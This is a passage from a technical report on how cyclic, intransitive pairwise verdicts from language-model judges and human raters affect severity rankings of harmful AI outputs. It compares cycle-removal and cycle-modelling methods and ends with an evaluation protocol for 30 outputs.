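In the earlier four-output example, A beats B, B beats C, C beats A, and all three beat D. Deleting any one of the three links among A, B and C breaks the cycle, so the scores depend on which link the program deletes.

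| Deleted link | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | −3 |
| A over B | 0 | 2 | 1 | −3 |
| B over C | 1 | 0 | 2 | −3 |
| C over A | 2 | 1 | 0 | −3 |

Before any deletion, A, B and C are tied, which is a fair summary of the verdicts. Deleting a link replaces the tie with an order that the verdicts don't support. A program that considers the size of each majority would delete the weakest link, C over A, and rank the outputs A, B, C, D, even though about 73% of judgments called C worse than A.

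Another approach is to discard whole sets of comparisons, as Huang, Sun and Yang (2026) do in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*. They had a judge compare 20 models' answers to 80 questions, each in its original wording and four rewordings. This gave 50 comparison graphs in each of eight subject areas. They counted the cycles of three and four models in each graph, kept the 25 graphs with the fewest, and fitted Bradley–Terry scores to samples of those.

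*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cleans a judge's training data. It finds groups of answers in which a chain of wins or ties leads from every answer to every other, ranks the answers in each group by number of wins, and drops the verdicts that disagree with this ranking. In the four-output example, A, B and C have two wins each, so the method would treat them as tied and drop all three verdicts in the circle. It removed about 20% of the paper's training data.

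*Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds up several judges' votes on each pair, then removes every cycle by deleting links with as little total weight as possible. An earlier version, *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators* (2024), tested this by having three small judges pick the best of ten answers to each question from five benchmarks.

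| Method | Measure | Cycles left in | Cycles removed or reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Trained model's score on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests | 51.4 | 52.7 |
| Huang and colleagues | Distance from Chatbot Arena's ranking (0 is identical, 1 is reversed) | 0.068 | 0.056 |
| Yu and colleagues | Trained judge's agreement with people | 66.5% | 67.1% |
| Hu and colleagues | Average benchmark score of the chosen answers | 54.87 | 56.05 |

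All four methods helped, but only a little. Liu and colleagues report the highest score reached at any point in two training runs, so luck could account for part of the 1.3-point gain. With GPT-5 as the judge, nearly all the net improvement from filtering came from two of the eight subject areas, and the ranking got worse in the humanities. In the ELSPR experiments, the share of answers in cyclic groups fell from 64% to 51%, but agreement with people rose by only the equivalent of about four questions in 650. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, combining judges helped more than removing cycles. The best of the three small judges scored 52.73 alone, and the combination scored 54.87 before any cycles were removed.

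Having fewer cycles is also a poor goal in itself. Liu and colleagues tried four judge prompts and found that the more accurate ones produced more cycles, with a correlation of 0.98. The most accurate prompt was right 85.7% of the time and gave cyclic verdicts on 6.7% of samples, while the least accurate was right 76.8% of the time and gave them on 2.3%. A red team that chose the prompt with the fewest cycles would therefore have chosen the least accurate one. Four prompts are too few to establish a rule, though, and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy of the judges they tested and relatively few cycles.

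The main objection to removing cycles is that they may be a real finding. The cycle among a scam, a tracking guide and a false health claim, for example, may exist because the three do different kinds of harm. Deleting a link makes the ranking consistent but hides the fact that most raters disagreed with part of it. Filtering out whole sets of comparisons could be worse, because it might discard the sets that mix different kinds of harm and keep the easy ones.

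The published results don't answer this objection. Most of the benchmarks that Hu and colleagues used consist of mathematics, programming and factual questions with correct answers, so preferring a wrong answer to a right one is an error. Their proof that the method works also assumes that the true pattern has no cycles and that each judge's verdicts distort it at random. Huang and colleagues acknowledge the limitation in their theory. With enough comparison graphs, a majority vote on each pair recovers the true pattern even if it has cycles. If they keep only graphs without cycles, the result can at best be the ranking closest to that pattern.

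Removing cycles is reasonable when a program needs a single winner or a training signal, or when the cycles disappear when the comparisons are repeated. A red team that removes them from a severity measurement should publish the original cyclic share and the deleted comparisons.

### Modelling the cycles

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, keep the cycles and add a term for them to an ordinary score. Their hybrid model gives the log-odds that i beats j as

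Y_ij = (r_i − r_j) + v_iᵀ W v_j

Here r is a single score, v is a short list of numbers for each output, and W is a matrix that makes the last term change sign when i and j swap places. If each list contains two numbers, the last term has the same form as in the multidimensional Elo of Balduzzi and colleagues. Unlike multidimensional Elo, the hybrid model uses a language model to compute r and v from the text, so it can also predict comparisons between outputs that nobody has judged.

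Huang and colleagues built test sets in which three answers formed a cycle and a fourth beat them all. The hybrid model learned to pick the fourth answer faster than an earlier model with only the cyclic term, and reached higher final accuracy. They then tested the models on RewardBench 2, where the task is mostly to pick the one good answer out of four.

| Language model | Measure | Single score | Cyclic term only | Hybrid |
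|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | Average | 55.93 | 56.40 | 57.63 |
| Gemma 2B | Safety questions | 80.67 | 81.11 | 82.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Average | 70.10 | 70.08 | 70.95 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Safety questions | 92.67 | 92.22 | 92.89 |

The improvements are small. In one version of the Llama model, the average rose by 0.58 points when a constraint meant to help was removed, so differences of this size may not mean much. The benchmark also provides little evidence about cycles, because a model gets full marks if the good answer beats the three bad ones, whether or not the bad ones form a cycle.

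The hybrid model's drawback is that it does not produce a single order. As with multidimensional Elo, r alone has the problems of any Elo-style score. Also, r is not exactly the gradient component. The cyclic term should cancel out on average, but it did not fully do so in the trained model that Huang and colleagues checked, and they acknowledge that this term may contain some of the ranking.

Some methods train language models towards a Nash equilibrium, a mix of answers that no other answer beats on average. For the four-output example, with log-odds as the payoffs, the mix is 40% A, 20% B, 40% C and no D. The mix separates the three worst outputs from D, but its percentages don't measure how harmful each output is.

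The several-orders model of Chawla and colleagues is easier to interpret. It gives the probability that i beats j as

p_ij = Σ_k π_k × [α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) / (1 + e^−(θ_ik − θ_jk))]

In the model, a fraction π_k of the judgments follows order k, in which output i has the score θ_ik, and α_k is the chance of a random answer. Fitting the model to people's choices about whom a runaway car should hit produced three orders. The largest, with 59% of the judgments, ranked sparing children and pregnant women above sparing executives and criminals. The second, with 26%, ranked sparing doctors and executives above sparing children and pregnant women. The third, with the remaining 15%, had no clear interpretation.

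A red team could learn more from a result like this than from a cyclic share, because it describes what the disagreement is about. But nobody has independently confirmed that the orders are real. In tests on simulated data, the model recovered up to four orders well but did worse with five.

### Changing the question

A red team can also make cycles less likely by having judges compare only similar outputs, such as scams with other scams or answers to the same prompt. Judges then have less reason to switch criteria. But the scores no longer show whether the worst scam is worse than the worst stalking guide.

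Another option is to specify the criterion more precisely. "Which answer would help a competent attacker more?" leaves less room for interpretation than "Which answer is more harmful?" Wan and colleagues found that evaluators work from different definitions of harm, so stating the criterion also makes results easier to compare. But the evidence that a precise criterion prevents cycles is weak. Checklists of criteria barely reduced GPT-4-Turbo's intransitive verdicts on general questions. A narrow criterion can also produce a consistent ranking by leaving out much of what makes an output harmful.

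A panel could give the scale fixed points by describing five anchor cases of increasing severity and having judges compare every output with all five. Judges should find an output more severe than every anchor up to some level and less severe than every anchor above it. If they find it more severe than the fourth anchor but less severe than the second, their verdicts contradict the panel's order, and someone should review them. For 30 outputs, this takes 150 comparisons instead of the 435 needed to compare every pair, and outputs from different models become comparable because they share the same anchors. But the panel has to settle the trade-offs between kinds of harm in advance, as the designer of a fixed scale does. The case for anchors is based on reasoning rather than tests with harmful outputs.

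Grouping outputs into tiers avoids ordering those that the judges could not order. The groups that Yu and colleagues use to find bad training data could serve as tiers. In the four-output example, A, B and C form one tier and D another, and every output in the upper tier beats every output in the lower one. However, one stray verdict can merge separate tiers. If 30 outputs are in perfect order except that the mildest beats the most harmful, all 30 fall into a single tier. A practical rule therefore has to tolerate a few reversals that noise could explain.

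### A protocol for 30 outputs

A red team with 30 harmful outputs could combine these ideas as follows. Evidence supports some of the steps, but the protocol as a whole is untested.

1. Before anyone votes, write down the criterion, the type of harm in each output, the coding of the votes and the cutoffs for the final decision. This step rests mostly on reasoning.
2. Have five language-model judges compare all 435 pairs in both orders. Each judge gives 870 verdicts, and each pair gets ten votes. There is good evidence for using both orders, because swapping them often changes the verdict. The results of Hu and colleagues support using several judges.
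3. Have several people compare all pairs of the same ten outputs, chosen at random, in both orders. Each person gives 90 verdicts and completes all 120 triples, so the team can decompose each person's judgments separately. The choice of ten is a compromise between cost and coverage and rests on reasoning.
4. Have each language-model judge repeat 60 random pairs in both orders, once with the same question and once with a reworded one. Evidence supports checking the wording, since *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* found large effects on harm ratings.

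The team should check whether a few judges cause most of the cycles. *Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) extends the Bradley–Terry model by dividing each score gap by a number specific to the judge. A large number means that the judge's verdicts depend only weakly on the scores shared by all judges. On standard tests of text evaluation, this worked better than treating all judges equally, and the numbers correlated strongly with how often each judge's verdicts were cyclic. But if most judges preferred longer outputs, a judge that assessed harm could get a large number and appear unreliable. It is safer to use the numbers to decide which judges to investigate than to weight their votes.

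Next, the team calculates the cyclic share and the size of the cyclic component, and compares both with the values from votes simulated on a single scale. The mathematics is well established, but the simulation has to match the design. If typical log-odds are about 1 and all ten votes on a pair are independent, noise alone produces a share of roughly 31%. If each judge always gives the same verdict in both orders, the ten votes carry only as much information as five, and the share from noise alone rises to about 47%. The simulated judges should therefore agree with themselves as often as the real ones do. The software that Huang, Sun and Yang used to check their rankings warns at a fixed share of 20%, which noise alone would exceed in this design.

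A person should then read the triangles with the largest curl. Each pair belongs to 28 of the 4,060 triangles, so one odd verdict could fill the top of the list with triangles that share it. Choosing 20 triangles that share no pair avoids this. Mixing in 20 random triangles, without telling the reader which are which, guards against finding a clever explanation for every triangle. The reader notes whether each conflict looks like a mistake, a near-tie, a change of criterion or a clash between kinds of harm. Technical content needs an expert reader. This step is based on reasoning, although a careful retest helped in the earlier image-quality study.

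The final choice depends on where the cycles are. The rules below are also based on reasoning. The team should calculate a separate noise floor for each type of harm.

| Result | What to report |
|---|---|
| The share is within the range of noise, and neighbouring scores are clearly apart | Ranks, with margins of error |
| The share is within the range of noise, but many neighbouring scores overlap | Tiers |
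| The share is above the range of noise, but the cycles stay within groups that are clearly apart | Tiers |
| The share is above the range of noise overall, but within it for each type of harm | A separate scale for each type |
| The share is above the range of noise even within types, and no groups are clearly apart | The pairwise results, with no severity score |

More than one row can apply. If the cycles stay within clear groups and also disappear within each type of harm, the team can report broad tiers for all 30 outputs and a finer scale for each type. But the check within types is much weaker than the overall one, because ten outputs of one type have only 36 independent loops, compared with 406 for all 30 outputs. A share within the range of noise for one type may only mean that there were too few comparisons to detect a conflict.
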